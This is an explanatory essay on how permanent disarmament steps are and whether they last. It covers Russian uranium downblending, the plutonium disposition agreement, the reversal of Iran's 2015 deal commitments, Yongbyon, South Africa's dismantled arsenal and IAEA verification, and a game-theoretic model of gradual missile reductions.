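In February 1993 Russia agreed to sell the United States 500 tonnes of uranium from about 20,000 dismantled warheads for use as fuel in power stations. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the *isotope* (a variety of an element with a particular atomic mass) that sustains a chain reaction. *Enrichment* raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, while weapons normally use about 90 per cent.

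Dilution runs this process backwards, and it is much easier than enrichment:

1. Russian workers cut the metal warhead parts into shavings and heated them to form an oxide.
2. Chemical plants purified the oxide and turned it into uranium hexafluoride gas.
3. Operators mixed the gas with uranium enriched to only 1.5 per cent, while American monitors checked the blending.
4. Ships took the diluted uranium to the United States, where factories made it into fuel.

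Mixing one tonne of uranium at 90 per cent with 29 tonnes at 1.5 per cent gives 30 tonnes at just under 4.5 per cent. A bomb cannot use uranium at that level, but dilution alone is easier to reverse than the percentages suggest. Most of the effort in enrichment goes into the first few per cent, because that is when there is the most unwanted uranium to remove. By the standard formula, uranium at 4.5 per cent has already had about three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90 per cent.

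The step became permanent when American power companies burned the fuel, which generated about a tenth of US electricity for two decades. The last shipment arrived in December 2013, three months before Russia annexed Crimea, and Russia could not get the uranium back when relations worsened.

Russia could make more weapons uranium, however. It has the world's largest enrichment industry, with a capacity of roughly 27 million units of enrichment work a year. Making another 500 tonnes from natural uranium would take about 96 million units, or nearly four years' output if Russia stopped making reactor fuel. Russia also still has an estimated 680 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, so the agreement removed a huge amount of material without leaving the country short of uranium for weapons.

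### Why plutonium was harder

The Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement of 2000 committed the United States and Russia each to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium they no longer needed for defence. The combined 68 tonnes would have been enough for about 17,000 warheads.

Nobody can dilute weapons plutonium the way Russia diluted its uranium, because there is no plentiful, harmless isotope of plutonium to mix in. Mixing it with a different element is easier to reverse, because chemists can separate two elements with acids and solvents, whereas separating two isotopes of the same element takes a plant full of centrifuges.

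The two governments therefore planned to burn most of it in reactors as *mixed-oxide fuel*, or MOX, a blend of plutonium oxide and uranium oxide. A reactor splits some of the plutonium and changes the mix of isotopes in the rest, which makes it less suitable for weapons. The remaining plutonium is inside used fuel so radioactive that extracting it would require a heavily shielded plant.

Russia built a MOX factory. The United States started one in South Carolina, but costs rose so much that in 2016 the Obama administration moved to abandon it in favour of a method called "dilute and dispose". Workers would mix plutonium oxide with an inert powder, pack it in drums and bury it in a salt formation more than 600 metres below New Mexico. In 2019 a government watchdog put the cost at about $19 billion over three decades, according to Latitude Media's *DOE advances talks to fuel advanced nuclear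 reactors with old plutonium*.

Russia objected that the United States could dig the plutonium up again. Russia was right about the chemistry, since burial leaves the isotopes unchanged and anyone who recovered the drums and separated out the powder would have weapons-grade plutonium. But reopening a deep salt mine and processing thousands of drums would be slow, expensive and easy to see from a satellite. The United States would also have little reason to do it, since it keeps a large stock of plutonium for its weapons programme. The two sides had no agreed test to settle the matter, and the IAEA likewise has none for "practically irrecoverable" waste.

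Russia had a stronger case on procedure. The agreement required Russia's consent to a new disposal method, and the United States went ahead without waiting for it. In October 2016 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing "unfriendly actions" by the United States.

### The plutonium agreement's legal status

On 27 October 2025, Putin signed a law formally ending Russia's participation in the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement. Sources disagree on whether the agreement was ever in force. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of arms control experts, argues in *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) that it was not. The panel says that Dmitry Medvedev signed a ratification law in June 2011, but that Russia never officially published it, so it could not take effect. The University of Padova Human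 Rights Centre's *Russia formally withdraws from the Protocol for the elimination of military plutonium* describes the agreement as in force from July 2011.

Russia's promise not to use the 34 tonnes of plutonium for weapons, weapons research or any other military purpose seems to have outlasted the agreement. Putin made the promise in a 2016 decree. The 2025 law does not mention that decree, so IPFM concludes that the ban probably still applies, though its legal status is unclear. The ban works like a survival clause, except that Putin could revoke it with another decree. The plutonium is still in storage, so there is no physical barrier to military use.

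The United States has also largely given up on burial. In May 2025 Donald Trump ordered a halt to dilute and dispose, except for work the government legally owes South Carolina. The US Department of Energy (2026) now hopes to turn nearly 20 tonnes of surplus plutonium into fuel for advanced reactors, and began negotiating with five companies in May 2026. The material on offer consists of 4.4 tonnes of metal and 15.3 tonnes of oxide (American Nuclear Society, *DOE selects five companies to negotiate receipt of surplus U.S. plutonium*). It may be a long time before anyone burns it, since the United States has no reactors of the type that run on MOX (Kovac, 2026, *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons*).

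Money explains much of the difference between the two agreements. Russia earned about $17 billion from its uranium, and American power companies wanted to buy it. MOX costs more than ordinary fuel, so both governments would have had to pay to get rid of their plutonium. Permanence does not explain why only the uranium agreement succeeded, because burning plutonium as MOX would also have been very hard to undo.

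There is no sign that either country has put its 34 tonnes back into weapons. So far, then, leaving the plutonium in storage has had much the same effect on their arsenals as burning the uranium, but a future government could still use the plutonium.

### What Iran did under the 2015 deal

On 14 July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran had to take the main physical steps before most of the relief began on 16 January 2016.

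Disabling the reactor at Arak looked like the most permanent step. Iran had almost finished building the reactor, and its used fuel would have contained enough plutonium for weapons, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*. Iranian workers removed the *calandria*, the large vessel that holds the fuel, and filled its openings with concrete. The IAEA (2016) verified that nobody could use the calandria in a reactor again.

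Even this step left much in place. The deal's text, published by EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, let Iran keep the ruined vessel. It also called for Iran to reuse as much of the site as possible for a redesigned reactor that would produce less plutonium. In 2019 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said Iran had secretly bought replacement tubes for the vessel before filling the originals.

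Iran also got rid of 98 per cent of its enriched uranium, mostly by shipping about 11 tonnes to Russia. It removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, two-thirds of its total, and put them into storage under IAEA monitoring, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Iran stored them at Natanz, the site of its main enrichment plant. About 2,000 of the centrifuges came from Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, where Iran had to stop enriching uranium.

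| Step completed by January 2016 | What Iran needed to undo it | Position when Israel attacked in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Arak reactor vessel filled with concrete | A new vessel | Reactor unfinished and never fuelled |
| Nearly all enriched uranium removed | Working centrifuges and time | 9.9 tonnes, some of it close to weapons grade |
| Over 13,000 centrifuges put in storage | Reinstallation, or new machines | Over 20,000 centrifuges installed |
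| Enrichment at Fordow stopped | A supply of uranium gas | Fordow enriching to 60 per cent |

### How Iran reversed the steps

The United States announced its withdrawal from the deal on 8 May 2018. Iran kept to it for another year and then abandoned it in stages, as the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes.

| Date | What Iran did |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded the deal's limits on its uranium stock and on enrichment (3.67 per cent) |
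| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow |
| January 2021 | Began enriching to 20 per cent |
| February 2021 | Stopped carrying out the deal altogether, including its extra inspections |
| April 2021 | Began enriching to 60 per cent |
| June 2022 | Removed the cameras and other equipment that the IAEA had installed under the deal |

The IAEA estimated that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, almost 49 times what the deal allowed. Most of it was enriched to 5 per cent or less. The dangerous part was the 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent, which would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes about 99 per cent of the work needed to reach 90 per cent.

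Analysts usually measure this danger by *breakout time*, which is how long a state would need to reach a forbidden capability if it rushed to get there before others could stop it. For Iran, they count the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, though building the bomb itself would take longer. American officials put this at two or three months before the deal, about a year while the deal was working, and less than two weeks by 2023. So short a time leaves other governments almost no chance to detect a breakout and respond.

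Iran could have rebuilt in less than the six years it took from 2019 to 2025. It moved in stages partly to put pressure on the other parties, and it went from 20 per cent enrichment to 60 in only about three months.

Shipping out the uranium delayed Iran somewhat. If the 11 tonnes had stayed in Iran under seal, Iran could have fed that uranium into its centrifuges as soon as it decided to leave, and breakout would have taken a few months from the start. Instead, it had to build up a new stock, which it could do because the deal had let it keep centrifuges running.

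### After the strikes

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating and hit several workshops that made centrifuge parts. Israel also hit the Arak reactor, although it contained no nuclear material. Iranian officials later said that Iran had stopped enriching uranium because of the damage, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

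The strikes destroyed far more equipment than the deal had removed, but left other governments knowing much less. Under the deal, inspectors knew where the stored centrifuges were and how much uranium Iran had. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) said in June that the agency could not give the size, composition or location of the uranium stock, or the number of centrifuges. Since the strikes, Iran had let inspectors into only one of its nuclear sites, the Bushehr power station.

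The agency and Western governments believe most of the 60 per cent uranium survived, according to ThePrint. Iran kept much of it in tunnels at Isfahan, and in early 2026 satellites recorded vehicles coming and going at the entrance. Shortly before the first strikes, Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors have never seen. In November 2026 the agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

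The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. In June, American officials described a draft memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium (Associated Press, *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum*, 2026). By late November, talks had stalled over the stockpile (webindia123, *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict*, 2026). Iran also refused to discuss new inspections while Trump was threatening further attacks (Liechtenstein, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026).

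Dilution would be worth more now than in 2015, when Iran had thousands of working centrifuges and could have re-enriched diluted uranium fairly quickly. If the strikes wrecked nearly all its centrifuges, Iran would first have to rebuild a plant. But nobody outside Iran can confirm that they did, because inspectors lost track of its centrifuge production in 2021. The uninspected plant at Isfahan, or a secret one elsewhere, might be able to reverse the dilution.

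### The cooling tower at Yongbyon

North Korea took steps that were more spectacular but less useful. In 2007 it shut down its small reactor at Yongbyon, then its only source of new plutonium, in return for fuel oil and diplomatic concessions. American experts supervised work to disable the reactor and two related plants. On 27 June 2008 North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of foreign television crews.

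The tower got rid of the reactor's waste heat. Its demolition was permanent, easy to verify and visible from space, but engineers could cool the reactor in other ways. North Korea announced in April 2013 that it would restart the reactor, and satellite images suggested it was running by late August. Its engineers had used water from the nearby river instead of rebuilding the tower.

The reactor's used fuel, about 8,000 rods, mattered more, and it stayed in North Korea. After talks broke down in April 2009, North Korea expelled the inspectors and within months extracted enough plutonium from the rods for one or two bombs. Sending the rods abroad would have been much less dramatic on television, but it would have deprived North Korea of that plutonium.

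Even that would have closed only one route to a bomb. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a new uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon, which did not need the reactor.

### Did permanence make the steps last?

The Iran deal seems at first to show that irreversible steps can outlast an agreement. Iran filled a reactor vessel with concrete, and the reactor never ran. The centrifuges it stored were easy to replace or reinstall, and it had more than 20,000 in place by 2025. The same government took both steps under the same agreement and had the same reasons to reverse them after 2018.

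But Iran may have agreed to disable the reactor because it cared less about it than about its centrifuges, which it insisted on keeping throughout the negotiations. The reactor would have been a slower route to a bomb, because Iran also lacked a plant to extract the plutonium, and it promised not to build one for 15 years. Once it could enrich uranium to 60 per cent, it had even less need for plutonium. Iran might therefore have left the reactor alone even if it had not been filled with concrete.

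It is fairer to compare the exported uranium with the stored centrifuges, because both belonged to the enrichment programme, which Iran clearly valued. Exporting the uranium was the more permanent step, since Iran could not retrieve it from Russia. Iran still reversed the effect of both steps, though the permanence of the export probably delayed it by months, and perhaps longer.

Iran's changed position on exporting uranium also supports the sceptical view. In 2015 it shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium while it still had the machines to make more. In November 2026, with its known plants in ruins, its security chief Mohsen Rezaei said that Iran would not give up "a single atom", according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). Iran has good reason to distrust any new deal after the American exit and two rounds of attacks, so the difficulty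 of replacing the uranium cannot be the whole explanation. But its refusal fits the wider pattern that governments most dislike giving up what would take longest to replace.

The Russian and American agreements cannot settle the question because neither country needed the material for weapons. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, makes this point about plutonium in *The Irreversibility Paradox*. A real test would require a government to give up a bottleneck permanently, later want it back badly and have to rebuild it. Iran's exported uranium comes closest, but Iran was able to replace it because the deal had left the centrifuges intact.

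## South Africa: dismantling weapons while know-how remains

Möser (2025) points out in *Disarmament dividend* that South Africa is the only country that has built a nuclear arsenal and then dismantled it. It began taking its bombs apart in secret a year before it joined the NPT, and it kept the uranium. It has not built another bomb in the 35 years since it joined.

South Africa's programme began in 1971 as research into nuclear explosives for mining. By the late 1970s its aim was to deter an attack. All the bombs were *gun-type* weapons, the simplest kind, in which a propellant fires one piece of highly enriched uranium down a barrel into another to form a mass large enough for a nuclear explosion. By November 1989 South Africa had six bombs, five deliverable and one meant only for an underground test. It had also made the uranium core and some other parts of a seventh.

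The whole programme cost about $200 million, according to Stumpf (1995), the nuclear official who chaired the dismantling committee. If an enemy threatened South Africa's territory, the government planned to tell powers such as the United States about the bombs and then perhaps test one, hoping that outsiders would step in. It did not plan to use the bombs in battle.

### From decision to disclosure

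The dates below come from Stumpf and the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). Armscor, the state arms company, had built and stored most of the bombs, and the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) had made the uranium.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 1989 | F. W. de Klerk becomes president |
| November 1989 | The government decides to stop making nuclear weapons |
| 1 February 1990 | The AEC closes the pilot plant that enriched the weapons uranium |
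| 26 February 1990 | De Klerk orders the dismantling of all six bombs and the unfinished seventh |
| July 1990 | Dismantling begins |
| 14 March to 6 September 1991 | Armscor returns the uranium to the AEC |
| 10 July 1991 | South Africa joins the NPT |
| 16 September 1991 | Its agreement on IAEA inspections takes effect |
| 30 October 1991 | It declares its nuclear material and facilities |
| 17 to 23 March 1993 | Officials destroy documents about the weapons |
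| 24 March 1993 | De Klerk tells parliament about the programme |
| April to August 1993 | An IAEA team makes three visits to check his account |

De Klerk told parliament that South Africa had fully dismantled its weapons before it joined the treaty. This was not quite true of the uranium, because Armscor returned the last of it eight weeks after South Africa joined.

The other parts may have lasted much longer. Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, writes that the bombs stayed in storage until 1993, intact except for their uranium, in case the government changed its mind. But Stumpf says dismantling was essentially complete by the end of June 1991. Both were well placed to know, since Stumpf oversaw the work and Kelley, an American weapons engineer, inspected the results for the IAEA. If Kelley is right, South Africa could probably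 have rearmed within months at any time before 1993, because the uranium was only about 15 kilometres away.

### Checking 15 years of uranium production

The IAEA started work in November 1991, 16 months before de Klerk admitted that the weapons had existed. It had to find out whether South Africa had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had ever made.

Inspectors began with a uranium-235 balance. An enrichment plant concentrates uranium-235 without creating any, so apart from small losses, all the uranium-235 that enters must come out in either the enriched product or the leftover *depleted uranium*. If the declared amounts of these two contain less uranium-235 than went in, the difference could be in a hidden bomb.

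The depleted uranium makes this sum unreliable. A plant that leaves 0.5 per cent uranium-235 in its depleted uranium needs more than 400 kilograms of natural uranium to make one kilogram enriched to 90 per cent. The depleted uranium then contains about 2.1 kilograms of uranium-235, compared with 0.9 kilograms in the product. If inspectors mismeasure the 2.1 kilograms by 10 per cent, the error equals almost a quarter of the uranium-235 in the product. For a plant that has made several hundred kilograms, the error could be enough for a bomb.

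The managers of South Africa's pilot plant thought depleted uranium was nearly worthless and did not measure it carefully. They had filled more than 270 cylinders with it, and Stumpf says these held far more uranium-235 than all the highly enriched uranium did. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported an apparent discrepancy in the plant's uranium-235 balance.

The team also worked out how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, using thousands of records of when each section ran, what went in and came out, and how much electricity the plant had used since 1980. The South African process needed a lot of electricity, so low consumption in a given month would rule out high production. By September 1993 the team had greatly reduced the discrepancy, and it concluded that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced.

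The inspectors were fortunate that many of South Africa's records went back to the mid-1970s, since IAEA agreements require countries to keep such records for only five years.

The inspectors could not tell from uranium accounts what the uranium had been for. In 1992 they visited Vastrap, a military range in the Kalahari Desert, and looked around a corrugated metal building that the air force supposedly used as a store and workshop. They found no evidence of nuclear testing, and no test had taken place. But South Africa had dug two shafts there for nuclear tests, and the building was very probably the corrugated iron shed that, according to Stumpf, South Africa built over one of them in 1987.

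### Destroying the documents

After de Klerk's speech, the inspectors could ask about the weapons directly. Armscor had kept a logbook for each finished bomb, and the team found that the logbooks matched handwritten lists of dismantled parts and the identification numbers on surviving parts. It also compared Armscor's uranium records with the AEC's and concluded that all the highly enriched uranium supplied for weapons had come back. In July 1993 inspectors watched workers fill the Vastrap shafts with sand and reinforced concrete plugs. The two sides had agreed that the shafts would count as useless once repairing them was harder or more expensive than digging new ones.

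However, nobody had recorded the dismantling of the test device or the experimental models, or how much natural and depleted uranium had gone into the programme. Officials had destroyed most of the secret documents by the day before de Klerk's speech, and Armscor had already cut up or melted many parts. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, says this left inspectors dependent on circumstantial evidence. His first lesson for future cases is not to destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it thoroughly.

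South Africa also had a good reason to destroy the documents, because anyone who obtained the drawings could have used them to build a bomb. For the same reason, the IAEA advised South Africa to destroy any remaining drawings, photographs and parts that would reveal the size or design of the uranium core, and to destroy the archive after three months.

The two aims conflict less than they seem to because they depend on different documents. Design drawings show how to build a bomb but are poor evidence of how many a country has built. Uranium accounts and electricity records are much better evidence of how many it could have built, and would be little help to someone trying to make one. South Africa kept most of its production records, which is largely why the inspectors could reach any conclusion. Another state that disarmed could destroy its drawings early, after inspectors with the right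 clearance had seen them, and keep its production records until the inspectors had finished.

The IAEA then lost most of its own records of the visits. According to Kelley, some turned up in 2008, but a clerk destroyed them.

The agency took until 2010 to conclude formally that all nuclear material in South Africa was in peaceful use. Some of the delay came from another discrepancy, which inspectors had found at a second, larger plant that had made uranium for power stations. Heinonen (2014), in *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, notes that work on it continued after the 1993 findings. Some independent researchers still question whether South Africa disclosed all the highly enriched uranium it made, according to South African History Online. Nobody has shown that any is missing, but records from the 1970s and 1980s cannot rule out a small error.

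### What South Africa kept

The weapons uranium went to Pelindaba, the AEC's main site near Pretoria. The South African news site BusinessTech has described it as locked in a former silver vault and enough for half a dozen bombs, based on a 2015 investigation by the Center for Public Integrity, an American news organisation. The Center put the stock at about 220 kilograms and reported that South Africa had refused repeated American requests to give it up.

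The uranium is under IAEA inspection, and South Africa has used some of it to make medical isotopes. But Pretorius (2024) notes in *Staying the course* that the government has not given up the material or its right to enrich more. She expects it to give these up only as part of a wider move by nuclear-armed states to disarm.

South Africa no longer has an enrichment plant. After the pilot plant closed in 1990, workers dismantled it under IAEA supervision. The larger plant closed in March 1995 because the fuel it made was too expensive. South Africa could make a few bombs from the enriched uranium it has, but to make more it would have to build a new plant or buy enriched uranium abroad.

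South Africa still has a civilian nuclear industry, including a research reactor at Pelindaba and the Koeberg plant, which was Africa's only operating nuclear power station in 2025 (Energize's *South Africa named strategic hub for African nuclear energy plans*).

The weapons engineers moved to other jobs. Kelley thought Somchem, an explosives and missile factory near Cape Town, had kept the most useful expertise. Its staff could calculate how explosives compress metal, which matters for more advanced bombs. They had also made carbon-fibre rotors for centrifuges.

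Some of this expertise may have helped other countries. In 1993 a former bomb factory was making magnets of a type used in centrifuges. Kelley suspects this work benefited the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who sold enrichment technology to Iran and Libya.

### Tacit knowledge and "uninvention"

Destroying drawings does not remove the skills of the people who used them. Sociologists call these skills *tacit knowledge*, or know-how that people gain through practice and cannot fully write down. For example, an experienced machinist may hear that a cut is going wrong but be unable to explain to a beginner how to hear it.

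In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), University of Edinburgh sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi challenged the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. They argued that if all designers stopped work and retired without training successors, some of their skill would disappear. The weapons would then be uninvented in a limited sense, because a later government would still have the physics textbooks but would have to reinvent part of the craft rather than copy it.

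MacKenzie and Spinardi drew some of their evidence from interviews with American weapons designers, who said that their computer models only approximated a nuclear explosion and that it took years of experience to judge when to trust the results. They also drew on earlier research by the sociologist Harry Collins, who had studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. None of the laboratories succeeded from published papers alone, and all of them needed contact with someone who had already built one.

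Their other evidence was historical. Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test a copy until 1949. British scientists had worked on the American project, yet Britain took from 1947 to 1952 to build its own bomb. Both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, which weakens this evidence because that work would have taken years even with perfect instructions.

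An American experiment suggests the opposite. In the 1960s a weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. In about three years they produced a design that experts thought would work. But they never had to build it, and much of the tacit knowledge lies in manufacturing.

Mayhew and colleagues are also sceptical, calling it virtually impossible to eliminate the knowledge behind a weapons programme because the science is old and a determined government could recover it. This is compatible with the view of MacKenzie and Spinardi, who argue only that rebuilding would be slower.

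South Africa built gun-type bombs, which are about the easiest kind to reinvent. Kelley says they are fairly easy to design and need no nuclear test. The programme still had trouble with the engineering. In 1979 the government moved the work from the AEC's scientists to Armscor's engineers. A serious safety defect came to light around 1982, and Armscor did not complete a bomb that met its own standards until August 1987. A new team might face similar delays, though a government in a hurry could accept a cruder and less safe bomb.

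### Why South Africa never rearmed

The loss of equipment does little to explain why South Africa didn't rebuild its weapons. It still had the uranium, which is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain, and it had chosen a simple design. While its former engineers were still available, it could probably have built a crude bomb within a year or two, but it could not have built a large arsenal without an enrichment plant.

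Treaty duties made rearming riskier. If South Africa took uranium out of the vault, IAEA inspectors would probably notice quickly. A 1993 law also made it a crime for any South African to help develop nuclear weapons. But the government accepted these duties because it had already decided to disarm. Stumpf says the government had not seriously considered joining the NPT in the 1970s because it expected no benefit from membership without political reform at home.

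South Africa had been fighting in neighbouring Angola, where Cuba had as many as 50,000 soldiers. According to Stumpf, the bombs became unnecessary when the ceasefire and easing of tensions in the late 1980s removed the military threat they were supposed to deter. The timing fits this explanation, but the government had already limited the programme to seven bombs in September 1985, while the war was still going badly. Kelley thinks the armed forces had never had much use for the bombs.

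De Klerk also had political reasons to dismantle the bombs. He was ending apartheid, the system of white minority rule, and wanted to end South Africa's isolation. Some observers suspect that he also wanted to keep the bombs from a future government led by the African National Congress (ANC), the main anti-apartheid movement. The ANC greeted his 1993 announcement with suspicion, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. A wish to keep the bombs from the ANC might explain when de Klerk dismantled them, but it cannot explain why the ANC did not rebuild them after winning the 1994 election. The new government made nuclear disarmament part of its foreign policy, and rearming would have damaged the international standing it had gained.

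The threat and apartheid ended so close together that one case cannot show which change mattered more, but both changes reduced the demand for nuclear weapons. So Pavel Podvig's point about surplus Russian and American plutonium also applies to South Africa. He argues that reductions last mainly because governments no longer want the weapons, and that the disposal procedure matters less. *The Irreversibility Paradox* similarly calls irreversibility "above all, a political exercise".

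Early dismantling still had one clear benefit. If de Klerk had left the bombs for his successor, the new government would have inherited six working weapons and had to decide whether to give them up. Because he had them dismantled, a new government that wanted nuclear weapons would have had to decide to build them, which is a much harder step.

South Africa finished the hardest steps before inspectors arrived, so it is an unusually complete example of front-loading. But it has never left the NPT, so its history cannot show whether disarmament would survive an exit. A future government could leave on three months' notice and still have the uranium at Pelindaba. The IAEA would then lose its right under the treaty to check what happened to that uranium.

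## Who goes first: ordering permanent steps between rivals

South Africa dismantled its bombs without waiting for another country to disarm in return. Rivals usually want a trade, and permanent steps make trading risky. Suppose two countries agree to scrap 100 missiles each, and one finishes while the other has barely started. The slower country can stop and keep its missiles. The faster one can protest or impose sanctions, but it cannot get its own missiles back. If they had agreed only to remove the warheads, the faster country could put its warheads back on within days.

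Front-loading permanent steps is therefore risky, because the harder a step is to undo, the more a state loses if its rival fails to follow.

### The irreversibility paradox

*The Irreversibility Paradox*, by Joseph Rodgers and Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a related tension. Governments want the limits on their rivals to last, but also want to be free to respond if their own security worsens.

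In 1987 Sam Nunn, chair of the US Senate's armed services committee, urged Ronald Reagan to insist on an exit clause in the INF Treaty. Nunn feared that the Soviet advantage in tanks might one day force the United States to rely on nuclear missiles again. Rodgers and Williams consider the clause essential to the treaty's success. If they are right, the freedom to leave helped get missiles destroyed, and leaving could not undo that.

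They compared six agreements. The outcomes below include events since their study.

| Agreement | Room to leave or adapt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Exit clause; no inspections | Still in force, though the Soviet Union secretly broke it for about 20 years |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Exit clause; no end date | Ended in 2019 |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991 (parallel American and Soviet cuts to short-range nuclear weapons) | Not legally binding; no inspections | Quick cuts, but the US State Department later judged Russia's forces "inconsistent" with its pledges |
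| Plutonium agreement, 2000 | New disposal methods needed both sides' consent | Russia suspended it in 2016 and left in 2025 |
| New START, 2010 | Exit clause; fixed end date | Russia suspended it in 2023; expired in 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Not a treaty; Iran could keep enriching uranium | The United States left in 2018 |

The cases give only limited support to the finding that flexible agreements last longer. Rodgers and Williams use "flexibility" mainly to mean exit clauses and end dates. The biological convention, the INF Treaty and New START have almost the same exit clause, so the clause cannot explain why only one of them is still in force. The Iran deal was among the most flexible, yet the United States left it within three years. The INF Treaty required the most destruction and lasted 31 years.

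The biological convention is also an awkward success, because it lasted even though the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale and nobody had the right to inspect the Soviet program. The United States had little interest in building such weapons anyway. Governments may accept loose terms mainly for weapons they can do without. If so, lack of demand for biological weapons would explain both the convention's loose terms and its survival.

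Four of the six agreements involved only Washington and Moscow. An analysis in War on the Rocks, an American security magazine, recommends looking at a broader range of experience.

The evidence is better for the narrower claim that many governments will not sign without a way out. At a March 2022 meeting at Wilton Park, some participants worried that demanding irreversible steps might discourage states from disarming at all. The meeting's report also gives the opposite argument, that a state could leave a treaty with no exit clause only by breaking it, which other governments would punish more severely. The report's example is the disarmament of Iraq in the 1990s, but Iraq had just lost a war, so its case is weak evidence of what rivals would accept freely.

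### What inspectors learn

Inspection creates a similar problem. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the access inspectors need to catch cheating often gives them information that would help in a war, such as where a base is weakest. A workable deal needs enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If even the minimum access reveals too much, the two sides cannot make a deal.

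This trade-off between transparency and security helps explain which weapons the great powers limited between the world wars. The British Admiralty expected to hear about any new foreign battleship anyway, so naval limits did not need inspectors. Limits on armies and air forces did, and Britain refused inspection, partly because inspectors would have seen its low stocks of war material, which the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".

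Saddam Hussein had a more personal reason to refuse. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspections of his palaces and security offices. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the inspections could have revealed how his guards protected him.

During the INF negotiations in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept them at its own factories. To avoid this problem, it later proposed monitoring a single missile factory with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of other missiles made there.

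Inspectors usually have to count weapons before crews destroy them, so the first permanent step in a disarmament deal is often to give away information. Coe and Vaynman suggest using a third-party inspector who reports only whether a state is complying. This works only if both sides trust the inspector to be competent and discreet.

In one model of arms control, two rivals could always make a deal if inspectors could learn nothing except whether a state was cheating. But the model is about promises not to build new weapons. Destroying existing weapons adds a danger that even perfect inspection cannot remove, because a state may see immediately that its rival has stopped complying but be unable to recover the weapons it has already destroyed.

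### Why small steps can work when one large exchange fails

In *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, the economists Lockwood and Thomas (2002) analyse this danger mathematically, with disarmament as one of their examples. In their model, two players decide in each period how far to cooperate, and each gains from the other's cooperation but loses from its own. Neither can ever cooperate less than before, so a player who is cheated can respond only by withholding its next step.

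In an example with invented numbers, two rival countries have 160 missiles each. A country loses 2 points of security a year, from then on, for every missile it destroys, and gains 5 a year for every missile its rival destroys. Both countries value next year's points at 80 per cent of this year's. If both destroy all their missiles, each gains 160 × (5 − 2) = 480 points a year.

Suppose they agree to destroy all their missiles in the first year. A country that keeps its missiles while the other complies gains 160 × 5 = 800 points a year, which is more than 480, and the country that complied has nothing left to withhold. Both countries can see this in advance, so neither destroys anything.

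Now suppose each side destroys half its remaining missiles every year, and stops for good if the other misses a step. The table compares keeping to this schedule with refusing to take the first step.

| Year | Missiles each destroys | Missiles each has left | Points if both continue | Points for a country that refuses in year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 240 | 400 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 360 | 400 |
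| 3 | 20 | 20 | 420 | 400 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 450 | 400 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 465 | 400 |

A country that refuses does better for two years and worse from the third year on. If each year counts for 80 per cent as much as the year before, refusing and continuing are both worth 2,000 points in total. The countries face the same choice every later year, at half the scale. Halving is the fastest schedule that works, because with larger steps refusing would be worth more than continuing. A slower schedule gives both countries a clear reason to continue. If each destroys 40 per cent of its remaining missiles a year, continuing is worth about 1,846 points and refusing 1,600.

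For cases like this one, Lockwood and Thomas give a general formula. The largest share that each side can have destroyed by year *t* is:

share destroyed = 1 − *a*ᵗ, where *a* = cost ÷ (patience × benefit)

In this example, the cost is 2 points, the patience is 0.8 and the benefit is 5 points, so *a* is 0.5. No schedule works if *a* is 1 or more. With the same cost and benefit, that happens if the countries value next year's points at 40 per cent or less of this year's. A government that expects a war soon might be that impatient.

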